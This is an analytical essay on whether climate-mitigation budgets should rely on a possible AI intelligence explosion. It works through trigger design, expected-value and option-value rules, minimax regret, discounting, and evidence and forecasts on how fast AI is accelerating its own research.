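Outside review has begun, and the first results show why it is necessary. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company's case relied substantially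 on non-public evidence. METR has since published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026.

In a workable arrangement, each leading company would report to a national AI office every month, and outside auditors could check the records. Annual reports would be too slow. One filed in March 2026 would have put Anthropic's share of autonomous research at about 1%, and the next would not be due until March 2027. The office should also look at each company separately. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments might collect some of this data as industry-wide totals to protect commercial secrets, but an average can hide a company that is far ahead of the rest. If one company had automated 90% of its research and four others 30%, the average would be 42%, which would not set off the trigger even though the leader was well past the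 threshold.

The government must then decide what the trigger activates. One possible version is this:

| Policy | What happens at the trigger | What needs further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI security | Inspectors move into the company and test new models before it uses them internally | Pausing research, which would require signs of danger or failing oversight |
| Energy research | Officials review the tasks they have deferred and open the reserved pilot sites | Building plants on a large scale, which would require a successful pilot |
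| Jobs | The statistics office collects employment figures weekly | Raising the basic income, which would require actual job losses |
| Mitigation | The budget stays the same | Cutting it, which would require a proven remedy and enough time to build it |

The last row matters most for this government. Half-automated research is evidence about when more capable AI will arrive, but not about discovery or deployment. Officials under pressure to save money may treat the trigger as permission to stop laying power lines, so the plan should rule this out in writing.

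### Why past milestones changed so little

In the RAND report, Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. AI has already passed professional examinations, mastered tests that researchers designed to stay difficult for years, and reached consumers very quickly, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They explain that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people argue about their significance when AI reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody could foresee. They would use indicators to structure continuing assessment, without committing governments to particular responses.

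The warning is sound, but the history is weaker evidence against triggers than it looks. When AI passed a bar examination, officials could ignore it because no law or earlier promise required them to act. Spending on unemployment insurance, by contrast, rises when people lose their jobs, without another vote in parliament. RAND also notes that leading AI companies have safety frameworks that apply stricter protocols once a model shows particular dangerous capabilities. These examples suggest that thresholds can change behaviour if someone attaches a consequence to them beforehand.

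The consequence should still leave room for judgement. The government could make the cheap and reversible steps automatic, such as sending in inspectors and collecting weekly job figures. For the expensive steps, the trigger would start a review with a deadline, perhaps 30 days, after which ministers would have to act or publish their reasons for refusing. No rule can prevent them from refusing for bad reasons, but they would have to do so in public.

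The plan also needs a review date in case the trigger condition is never met. If AI is still doing less than half of AI research in 2035, the government should ask whether the inspectors, reserved sites and emergency powers are worth keeping. Otherwise, these emergency measures could become permanent even if no one can still justify them.

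## How likely a timely solution must be before waiting pays

A government that prepares for an intelligence explosion without relying on it does not cut its mitigation budget. Cutting it could still be the better policy if AI were likely enough to solve the problem in time, and a short calculation shows the probability required.

### The threshold rule

Suppose the government can either act now, at a cost C, and prevent a loss L, or wait for AI. Let p be the probability that capable enough AI arrives in time, and q the probability that it then solves the problem, which includes people building and using whatever it finds. The chance of a rescue is p times q, or pq. Without a rescue the government suffers the whole loss, so waiting costs (1 − pq)L on average. That is less than C only if

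pq > 1 − C/L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that acting costs $2 billion and prevents a $10 billion loss, and that p is 0.5 and q is 0.6. The chance of a rescue is then 0.3, so waiting costs $7 billion on average. Waiting would pay only if pq were above 0.8, and pq would be only 0.6 even if AI were certain to arrive in time. People who disagree about when AI will arrive therefore have no reason to disagree about spending the $2 billion.

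The ratio of C to L matters as much as the odds. If acting cost $8 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.2, and a 30% chance of a timely solution would be a good reason to wait. The claim that today's emissions cuts are expensive and ineffective therefore supports waiting, whatever the people who make it think about AI. The ratio also varies between measures in the same budget. Insulating a leaky house might cost 10% of the damage it prevents, while running an aircraft on synthetic fuel might cost 95% of the damage that prevents. With pq at 0.3, the government should keep insulating houses but could postpone the switch to synthetic fuel.

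The calculation so far assumes that the AI-designed remedy is free. If it costs R, the threshold rises to (L − C)/(L − R). In the first example, a remedy costing $1 billion raises the threshold to about 0.89. If the remedy costs as much as acting now, waiting never saves money.

One objection to the rule is that whoever chooses L can decide the answer. Raising the loss from $10 billion to $1 trillion moves the threshold to 0.998, so almost any waiting looks reckless. Another objection is that the rule uses only averages, while most people would pay something extra to avoid a small chance of ruin. A government can allow for this by giving catastrophic losses more weight, but then it has to justify both the weight and the loss.

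### Doing part of the job

Governments rarely choose between cutting all emissions and cutting none. Let a be the share they cut, from 0 to 1. They start with the cheapest cuts, so each further one costs more, and a simple way to represent this is a total cost of ka²/2, where k sets how steeply costs rise. If no rescue comes, the remaining emissions do damage of D(1 − a). The expected total is

ka²/2 + (1 − pq)D(1 − a)

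The government should keep cutting until the next cut costs as much as the damage it can expect to prevent. The next cut costs ka and the expected damage is (1 − pq)D, so the best share is

a* = (1 − pq)D/k, or 1 if the formula gives more than 1

Again for illustration, let D be $40 billion and k be $80 billion. With no chance of rescue, the government should cut its emissions by half, at a cost of $10 billion. With a 30% chance of rescue (pq = 0.3), it should cut them by 35%, at a cost of $4.9 billion. The emissions cuts shrink by 30% but the spending falls by 51%, because the government drops its most expensive measures. A government that ignored a real 30% chance would therefore waste a large amount of money.

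It wouldn't waste much, though, by ignoring the chance of rescue and cutting half its emissions anyway. Its expected total cost would be $24 billion, which is $0.9 billion more than the $23.1 billion at the best share. If it relied on rescue completely and cut nothing, the total would be $28 billion, which is $4.9 billion more than at the best share.

Under the formula, doing nothing is the best policy only if a rescue is certain, partly because the formula sets the cost of the first emissions cuts near zero. If even the cheapest cut cost a significant amount, a high enough chance of rescue could justify doing nothing, but some cuts, such as fixing leaks in gas pipes, nearly pay for themselves.

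If D is larger than k, a chance of rescue may not change what the government should do. If D is $120 billion, k is still $80 billion and pq is 0.3, the formula gives 1.05, so the government should still cut everything. It should cut less only once pq exceeds one third.

Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *The Geoengineering Put*, estimate how much the prospect of future geoengineering should change climate policy today. In their model, countries begin reflecting sunlight away from the Earth once warming reaches 2°C, and expecting this lowers today's best carbon price by about 3.4%, from roughly $70 to $68 a tonne. If the programme started earlier and held warming at 1.5°C, the reduction would be about 29%. The reduction is small in the main case because the cooling is decades away and the programme has a 0.5% chance each year of stopping permanently, after which the warming it had offset would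 occur.

These percentages apply to reflecting sunlight, and removing carbon from the air would justify a larger reduction. The model also assumes average waits of 40 years for cheap fusion and 50 for cheap carbon removal. Anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon would assume much shorter waits.

### Waiting in order to learn

Both calculations assume that the government decides once. In practice it will learn more about AI every year, and this can make waiting worthwhile even when acting now looks profitable. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the idea for land that can't be restored once it is developed, and Claude Henry reached a similar result that year. If the owner may later learn how valuable the wilderness is, keeping it has extra value, because the owner can still act on what they learn. Economists call this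 quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose the government is considering a $6 billion plant that removes carbon with today's technology. The plant will be worth $10 billion unless AI finds something better, which has a 30% chance of happening and would make the plant worthless. Building now brings an average gain of $1 billion (0.7 × 10 − 6). Suppose also that the government will know in two years whether AI has found something better, and that the delay would reduce the plant's value from $10 billion to $9 billion. Waiting, and then building only if the plant is still needed, brings an average gain of $2.1 billion (0.7 × (9 − 6)).

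Waiting is therefore better by $1.1 billion. It saves $1.8 billion on average by avoiding a 30% chance of wasting $6 billion, and it loses $0.7 billion through delay. Economists use "option value" for both the $1.8 billion and the $1.1 billion. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that the first, the quasi-option value, measures what learning is worth to someone who has waited. The second, the Dixit-Pindyck option value, measures the net advantage of waiting.

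The general rule, from Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), is to invest only when deferring would cost more than the information is worth. If delay reduced the plant's value by $3 billion instead of $1 billion, the expected cost of waiting would be $2.1 billion and the government should build now.

The weak point in the example is the two-year wait. A government can find out that AI has produced a better plant, but no event will show that AI never will. The government could wait two years, learn nothing and find the argument for waiting as persuasive as before. Option value justifies a delay only if the government can say what it expects to learn and by when.

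The government can also learn by building on a small scale. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, describes an "AI waiting paradox". If a company expects AI to improve quickly, AI becomes more valuable to it, but committing to today's version can become less attractive than waiting. A pilot can be better than committing or waiting if its lessons carry over to later versions. Learning from full use can also sometimes outweigh the benefit of waiting. By analogy, the government might build one carbon-removal plant instead of ten, so that it has trained engineers and a working permit process when a better design arrives.

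### Emissions are irreversible too

The government can't recover the money it spends on the carbon-removal plant, and the build-up of carbon dioxide while it waits is also nearly irreversible. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analyses the conflict between these two irreversibilities. A government that expects to learn more has a reason to emit less now, in case the damage turns out to be permanent, and a reason to invest less now, in case the equipment turns out to be useless.

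Many economists had assumed that the first reason was stronger. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, show that even the simplest model of global warming doesn't meet the standard mathematical conditions for that conclusion. Using an adapted empirical model, they also found that, for most of the values they tried, a government expecting better information about climate damage should cut emissions less now. Kolstad's numerical work, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), likewise found no significant effect from the build-up of greenhouse gases.

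The usual explanation for this is that, although carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, a government that gets bad news can still cut emissions more in later years. The gases already in the air severely limit its choices only if it would then want less carbon in the air than it could achieve by stopping all emissions.

However, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) show in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* that expecting science to advance can be a reason to start prevention earlier. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the case for avoiding irreversible steps holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. Later climate policy models differ on whether accumulated gases or sunk equipment matters more. The literature therefore doesn't establish option value as a general reason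 either to wait or to hurry.

These studies mostly concern learning how harmful warming is, whereas a government waiting for AI wants to learn whether AI will provide a solution in time. If it learns that AI won't, the cost of having waited depends on how much harder it is to catch up. *Economics of carbon-dioxide abatement under an exogenous constraint on cumulative emissions* (2018) models a government that must keep total emissions within a fixed limit. In the model, each year of delay raises the total cost, even after discounting, because the government must make deeper, more expensive cuts in the remaining years.

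The cost of delay can grow quickly. Suppose the government has to avoid 100 units of emissions over 20 years, and each year's cost is half the square of that year's cut. Avoiding five units a year costs 250 in total. If the government starts five years late, it has to avoid about 6.7 units a year, and the total rises to about 333. If it starts ten years late, the total is 500. The second five years of delay add twice as much to the total as the first five, so even if the first delay was reasonable, a second may not be.

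### If future people are much richer

One argument for doing less now doesn't require AI to do anything about the climate. It is Nordhaus's argument that later generations will be rich enough to afford the damage, with AI making them richer still. Economists build this into the discount rate, the annual rate at which they reduce the weight of future costs. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, give the standard formula, which comes from the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

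discount rate = ρ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, ρ is how much less a planner cares about people's welfare simply because they live later, and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Stern set ρ at 0.1% and Nordhaus at 3%, which largely explains why Stern wanted fast emissions cuts and Nordhaus wanted slow ones. Their dispute over ρ was about ethics, whereas an intelligence explosion would change g, which is a fact about the economy.

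With Stern's value for ρ and an illustrative η of 1.5, consumption growth of 2% a year gives a discount rate of 3.1%, and $1 trillion of damage in 30 years counts as about $400 billion today. If AI raised growth to 10%, the rate would be 15.1% and the same damage would count as only $15 billion. A government that was sure of such growth would have little reason to spend much on preventing that damage, even if it cared about future people almost as much as Stern does.

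But if it thinks the chance of 10% growth is only 20%, the damage counts as $323 billion (0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 15), just 19% less than without AI. Averaging the growth rates first would wrongly give growth of 3.6% and damage worth about $201 billion, which greatly understates the loss in the more likely future, where people are not especially rich.

The damage may also grow with the economy. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) added AI to DICE, Nordhaus's climate-economy model. In their more dramatic scenario, AI acts like a new industrial revolution, and economic growth per person reaches 4.1% a year by 2100, compared with 1.8% without AI. The best carbon price is lower than without AI in the near term but higher by 2100, at $557 a tonne instead of $356, because a larger economy emits more and has more output at risk.

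This supports a modest version of the argument for delay, in which the government does somewhat less now and considerably more later. It provides little evidence about waiting for AI to solve climate change, because Ye and colleagues assume that AI reduces emissions and helps people adapt, but doesn't produce a breakthrough in energy or carbon removal. Growth of 4.1% is also far below what many people expect from an intelligence explosion.

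Another weakness of the Ramsey formula is that it describes one representative consumer. If average consumption triples but a farmer's income stays the same, the farmer is no better able to bear a drought. Some losses also get worse as people get richer. People with plenty of money and few coral reefs might pay more to save a reef than people today would.

### When nobody agrees on the odds

All of these calculations need numbers for p and q, but experts can't agree on the probabilities or on the model that would yield them, a situation known as deep uncertainty. Sometimes their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 RAND report on long-term policy, Lempert, Popper and Bankes suggest asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the decision. In the first example the threshold was 0.8, so an expert who puts pq at 0.05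 and one who puts it at 0.6 should both advise the government to act.

If the experts' estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the government needs a rule that works without probabilities. One is minimax regret, which the statistician L. J. Savage set out around 1950. A policy's regret in a given future is how much more it costs than the best policy for that future. The government works out each policy's largest possible regret, then chooses the policy with the smallest one.

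The partial-action example, with D at $40 billion and k at $80 billion, gives the following results in billions of dollars:

| Policy | Cost without a rescue | Cost with a rescue | Regret without a rescue | Regret with a rescue | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on AI: cut nothing | 40 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Hedge: cut a quarter of emissions | 32.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Disregard AI: cut half | 30 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

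Minimax regret favours the hedge, because in either future it would cost the government at most $2.5 billion more than the best choice. A more cautious rule, which compares only the worst costs, favours disregarding AI, because its worst cost is $30 billion, the lowest in the first column.

The hedge has a serious flaw, despite looking attractive in the table. A quarter is also the share that the earlier formula recommends when pq is 0.5, so the government is acting as if a rescue had an even chance. It would do so even if every expert put the chance at 2%. Anyone who can get a far-fetched rescue added to the list of possible futures can therefore halve the emissions cuts in this example.

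According to the 2003 RAND report, Savage warned that the rule can be too sensitive to unlikely events with extreme consequences. He also thought it could be undemocratic, since a view counts equally whether one person holds it or a million do, and that people could manipulate it by lying about how much weight they give to each future. These are good reasons not to set a budget by this rule alone, and it is more useful for showing which mistakes would be serious.

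DeCanio and colleagues apply minimax regret to the dispute over discounting. They compare 43 policies across six climate models and seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%. Under every assumption they test about costs and damages, the policy with the smallest maximum regret is one designed for a 2% rate. In seven of their nine cases, that policy keeps peak warming below 2°C. A low rate does well because a planner who wrongly discounts the future heavily has much more to regret than one who wrongly gives it a lot of weight. If nobody cuts emissions, the loss is 0.79% of the present value of future world output at a discount rate of 5%, but 42% at a rate of 1%.

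Their model does not include a technology that solves the problem, and the planner chooses one path at the start and never revises it. Adding a possible future in which AI solves the problem would probably make the recommended cuts smaller, as it does in the table.

### Testing a policy against many futures

Lempert, Popper and Bankes also use regret, but they don't choose a policy by its worst case alone. In their method, robust decision making, analysts look for a policy that does reasonably well in a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. They use a computer to generate many varied futures and work out how each policy would perform in all of them. They then search for the futures in which a promising policy fails badly, revise the policy and test it again. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes this as a stress test that uses computing power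 to improve decisions instead of predictions.

A very small version for the climate budget might use four arrival dates for AI (2030, 2040, 2050 and never) and three construction times (5, 15 and 30 years). If discovery takes four years and the deadline is 2050, the AI solution comes in time in three of the twelve combinations. Construction has to take no more than 15 years if AI arrives in 2030, and no more than five if it arrives in 2040. Nobody has shown that the twelve futures are equally likely, so the result doesn't mean that the chance of success is 25%. But ministers can use it to see what they would have to believe to rely on AI, and they can ask engineers whether anyone has ever rebuilt an energy system in 15 years.

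In a real analysis, analysts would test thousands of combinations and also vary the price of the remedy, the damage from warming and the discount rate. They would look for conditions in which the other policies fail too, such as when a cheap remedy arrives just after a government that disregards AI has signed its 30-year battery contract. A government that found this weakness could keep the emissions cuts but sign shorter contracts.

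Robust policies are usually adaptive: officials plan from the start to revise them as they learn, using signposts much like the triggers in a contingency plan. The RAND report warns that leaders can pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices, and this applies directly to reliance on AI. A minister's promise to restore the mitigation budget "if AI disappoints" would be an example if it specified neither what evidence would count as disappointment nor where the money would come from.

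Robust decision making still requires judgement. Somebody has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include and what counts as doing reasonably well. The authors accept that no policy is likely to do well in every future, so people still have to decide which futures deserve more weight. This brings probabilities back in, but later in the analysis and with a clearer view of what depends on them.

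They also accept that robustness doesn't suit everyone. An entrepreneur who wants an enormous gain may care most about the few futures where it is possible, and may reasonably take a gamble that fails in the rest. This is probably the fairest description of Schmidt's bet. An investor can make such a bet with money they can afford to lose, but a government would be making it for everyone else, which was Marcus's complaint.

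### How the decision changes the odds

The threshold rule assumes that the government's decision doesn't affect p or q, but relying on a timely solution can make one less likely. Suppose the government stops building power lines because it expects AI-designed fusion plants, and the missing lines reduce q from 0.6 to 0.4. With p at 0.5, pq falls from 0.3 to 0.2, and the average cost of waiting in the first example rises from $7 billion to $8 billion.

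Expectations can also change what companies do before any government changes its policy. In Hartzmark and Shue's model, the prospect of cooling the planet later raises the value of fossil fuel companies today by about 6.5%. It also delays the breakthrough in carbon removal by about a year on average, because investors foresee lower carbon prices and therefore smaller rewards for inventing the technology. That delay is small in a wait of about 50 years, but it shows that hoping for a rescue can do harm even if nobody decides to rely on one.

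The opposite could happen with AI. If companies expected it to make carbon removal cheap, some might prepare sites and train staff early, which would raise q. Theory alone can't show which effect is larger.

To apply any of these rules to a real budget, the government needs evidence on four quantities:

- **p**, the chance that capable enough AI arrives while there is still time to use it.
- **q**, the chance that it then leads to a remedy that people can afford, agree to and build before the deadline.
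- **The cost of delay**, which includes both the damage done in the meantime and the extra cost of catching up if no rescue comes.
- **The effect of expectations on present action**, meaning how far the hope of a rescue changes what governments and companies do now.

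## Whether an intelligence explosion would arrive before the deadlines

Nobody knows when capable AI will arrive or when the deadlines will fall. The best evidence about when AI will arrive comes from inside the AI companies, because an intelligence explosion would begin with these companies automating their own research.

### How much AI research AI already does

The 26% figure for Anthropic's research comes from an index the company introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution by itself. The 26% is work at level 4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role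 in building AI surging?*, more than 90% of the research had reached at least level 3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none had reached level 5.

The amount of code engineers produce is a poor measure of how much faster research is going. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason, METR (2026) suggests in a July note, is that AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function. Another is that AI helps most with minor code that nobody would have bothered to write before, which may be worth only 5 to 20% as much as ordinary code. For example, if one eighth of an engineer's output were ordinary code and the rest were worth a tenth as much, eight times the code would have only 1.7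 times the value.

Making researchers more productive also doesn't speed up progress proportionally, because research needs computing power as well as labour. The METR note guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace, while Redwood Research guessed five times.

To measure the pace itself, METR's researchers then spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed around 15 staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the current speedup to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not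 caused it.

Staff using Anthropic's best internal model gave a much larger figure. They thought the model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If either METR's or Redwood's conversion is right, a true twelvefold gain would have much more than doubled the pace, so the staff are probably overestimating.

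Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The finding also covers only one company. But it is more credible than the company's own surveys, and it surprised people who had expected a smaller speedup. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

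Progress can also accelerate without a feedback loop. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI capability had sped up since 2023, and that the best explanation was the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. These models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. The shift probably doesn't account for all of METR's result, because METR's comparison period already included about a year of reasoning models.

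A doubled pace is still far from an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains had not reached the level needed to start one but were probably approaching it.

### From hours to months

METR also measures how long a task AI can complete. It times skilled people on a set of computer tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. Anthropic reports that this length rose for its own models from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in 2026, about as much as METR's tasks could measure.

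The length of tasks that AI can complete used to double every seven months. Anthropic estimates that it has recently doubled every four months, and Chan and colleagues estimate about every three. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the recent trend continues, AI will be able to complete projects of several months by mid-2028.

Hattiangadi and colleagues overstate the claim when they write that Chan's team predicts full automation of AI research by 2028. Chan's team says only that full automation within a few years "should be taken seriously", and calls its extrapolations tentative.

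The conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the fastest trend. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months from 16 hours in April 2026, it would reach almost 11 months of full-time work by July 2028. If progress fell back to a doubling every seven months, it would still reach about six weeks.

A larger difficulty is that the measure is incomplete. An AI that fails half its six-week projects still needs someone to identify the failures. Ord (2026) also points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the measure resembles the average time a machine runs before it breaks down. It could rise to infinity just because AI had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, though such an AI might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

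Anthropic's other results show the same unevenness. When the company asked Claude to make a small training program run faster, the best model achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026, whereas a skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Claude is less impressive at deciding what to do next. Anthropic's best model proposed a better next step than a human researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% five months earlier, but the test used only 129 moments that Anthropic had chosen because the researcher took an unhelpful turn.

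### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models in the November test met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

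These are serious weaknesses in a researcher, and they suggest that the last part of AI research will be harder to automate than the first. But the models are improving quickly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with 65% each. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month.

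Epoch's test also covers different work from what would drive an explosion. It is much easier for a company to check whether a training program runs faster than for Epoch to check whether a research plan is good. AI could therefore automate much of AI research while still falling short as an Epoch employee.

### The arithmetic of acceleration

Once AI can do all of AI research, doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers, but the next doubling is harder. Progress speeds up if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, because the extra researchers more than make up for the added difficulty, and it fades if r is below 1.

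Chan and colleagues write the relationship as

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Here A is the quality of the software and c is a constant. λ measures how much progress extra researchers bring, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and r is λ divided by β.

They take their values from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research. The central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. On average λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, so the exponent is 0.39. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 31%, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

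Software improvements now double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling after full automation took that long, the second would take about 3.4 months and the third 2.6. Nine doublings would take about 17 months in all, by which time progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. Different values of r give very different results:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
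|---|---|---|
| 1.39 (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01) | 24% shorter | About 17 months |
| 1 | The same | About 40 months |
| 0.7 (λ = 0.7, β = 1) | 23% longer | About nine years |

The calculation is cautious in starting the automated workforce at today's pace, even though that workforce would be far larger than today's. But it is generous in using a λ above 1. Standard growth theory, as Ord describes it, assumes that λ can't exceed 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months, which is slower but hardly reassuring.

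The value of r is much less certain. Two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1, one to 0.38. The data also come from years in which companies were adding computing power very quickly, and some software improvements help only when there is a lot of it. The estimates may therefore attribute to research some gains that came from more chips, in which case the true r is lower. They also leave out most of the improvements companies make after a model's initial training, and including those would raise r. The evidence favours an r above 1, but not strongly enough to plan a budget around it.

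Nine doublings would also make the software 512 times as efficient. Nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible, and r must fall below 1 when the room for improvement runs out.

### What else could slow it down

Diminishing returns are already part of r. Chan and colleagues discuss several other obstacles that the calculation leaves out.

One possible bottleneck is computing power for experiments. Researchers have to test new ideas, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. If test runs have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion. More efficient methods wouldn't help, because they would reduce the computing power needed for tests and training by the same proportion. But researchers can sometimes predict large-scale results from very small experiments, and automated researchers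 might get better at this. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

Training data are another limit, because the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the present rate of progress. Companies have responded by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. This works well for mathematics, programming and much of AI research, but less well in fields such as biology, where feedback is slow and expensive. The difference matters to the government with the climate budget, because the AI that an explosion produces first might be superb at designing AI but much less good at working out why a carbon-removal plant keeps clogging.

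Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and chip research overcomes such bottlenecks, but they have no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate. Anthropic suggests that one obstacle could be research taste, the ability to choose problems worth solving. The company argues that taste matters less than people think, since most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. But it also acknowledges that more computing power and data might not produce taste, in which case progress could stall until somebody has a new idea.

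### Ord's limit on the speed of the loop

Training runs take months, and Toby Ord shows why such delays matter. He focuses on the generation time, which is the time from one AI to the better AI it helps build.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an extreme case in 1985, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point the computers would be infinitely fast.

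Ord proves that growth can become infinite in a finite period only if the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero. If each pass through the loop must take at least some minimum time, this can't happen, however large each improvement is. He thinks such a minimum is very likely. A new kind of chip-making machine takes decades to develop, and better training methods take months. People can improve the software around a model in seconds, but that alone will bring only limited gains.

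He finds it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. Progress would speed up as AI shortened the loop, then settle at a steady and much faster rate once the loop couldn't get any shorter. Eventually it would level off when it reached another limit, such as data or the type of hardware.

An intelligence explosion could still be fast. If each generation of AI were twice as capable as the last, a six-month loop would bring a fourfold improvement in a year, and a one-month loop a 4,096-fold improvement. Ord also points out that a tenfold speedup, with no further acceleration, would produce a decade of progress every year.

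His most awkward result for governments is that data from a limited period can neither confirm that an explosion has begun nor rule it out, because later growth may speed up or stall for reasons the early data don't show. METR's doubling could therefore be the start of an explosion or nearly the whole of the speedup.

### When forecasters expect it

Forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different things:

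| Source | What it dates | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's goal | An AI researcher that can advance AI and alignment | March 2028 |
| Trend in task length (Chan and colleagues) | AI that completes projects of several months | Mid-2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Full automation of AI research (median) | End of 2028 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | AGI, by a fairly low standard (median) | About 2033 |
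| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task (median) | 2047 |
| The same survey | Full automation of labour (median) | 2116 |

Sarma and colleagues report the last three. The two survey answers are 69 years apart, although a machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job. Part of the gap is reasonable, because full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines. But a change of wording shouldn't move the date that much, so the survey is weak evidence about any particular year.

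The survey is also old, since the researchers answered it in 2023, before reasoning models and before AI wrote most of the code at leading companies. Metaculus updates faster but has its own bias. A forecasting site needs questions that can be clearly settled, and tests that are easy to settle tend to be easier for AI to pass.

Even whether today's models count as AGI depends on the definition. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. This definition excludes physical work and most whole jobs. The government needs AI that can invent a cheaper way to remove carbon, and such AI might come before or after AI that meets any of these definitions.

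Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved less than the others, staying at about 2028 since *AI 2027* came out. Mowshowitz thinks METR's finding put Anthropic several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and got nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Todd's forecast is the least reliable of these, because a share that rises from 1% to 26% in half a year can't keep rising at that rate for long, and the remaining tasks are likely to be the hard ones.

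### The record of earlier predictions

I. J. Good's guess of 1978 was one of many that failed. Sarma and colleagues cite research on old forecasts which found that people tended to expect AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they made the prediction. The data are limited, but the 2023 survey's median of 24 years away fits this pattern fairly well.

Recent forecasts have mostly erred by being too late, although people usually infer from older forecasts that today's are too early. In 2020 the Metaculus median for AGI was about 2070, fifty years away. By early 2026 it was about seven years away. If forecasters were just repeating the old habit of predicting AGI a fixed number of years away, the gap would have stayed the same.

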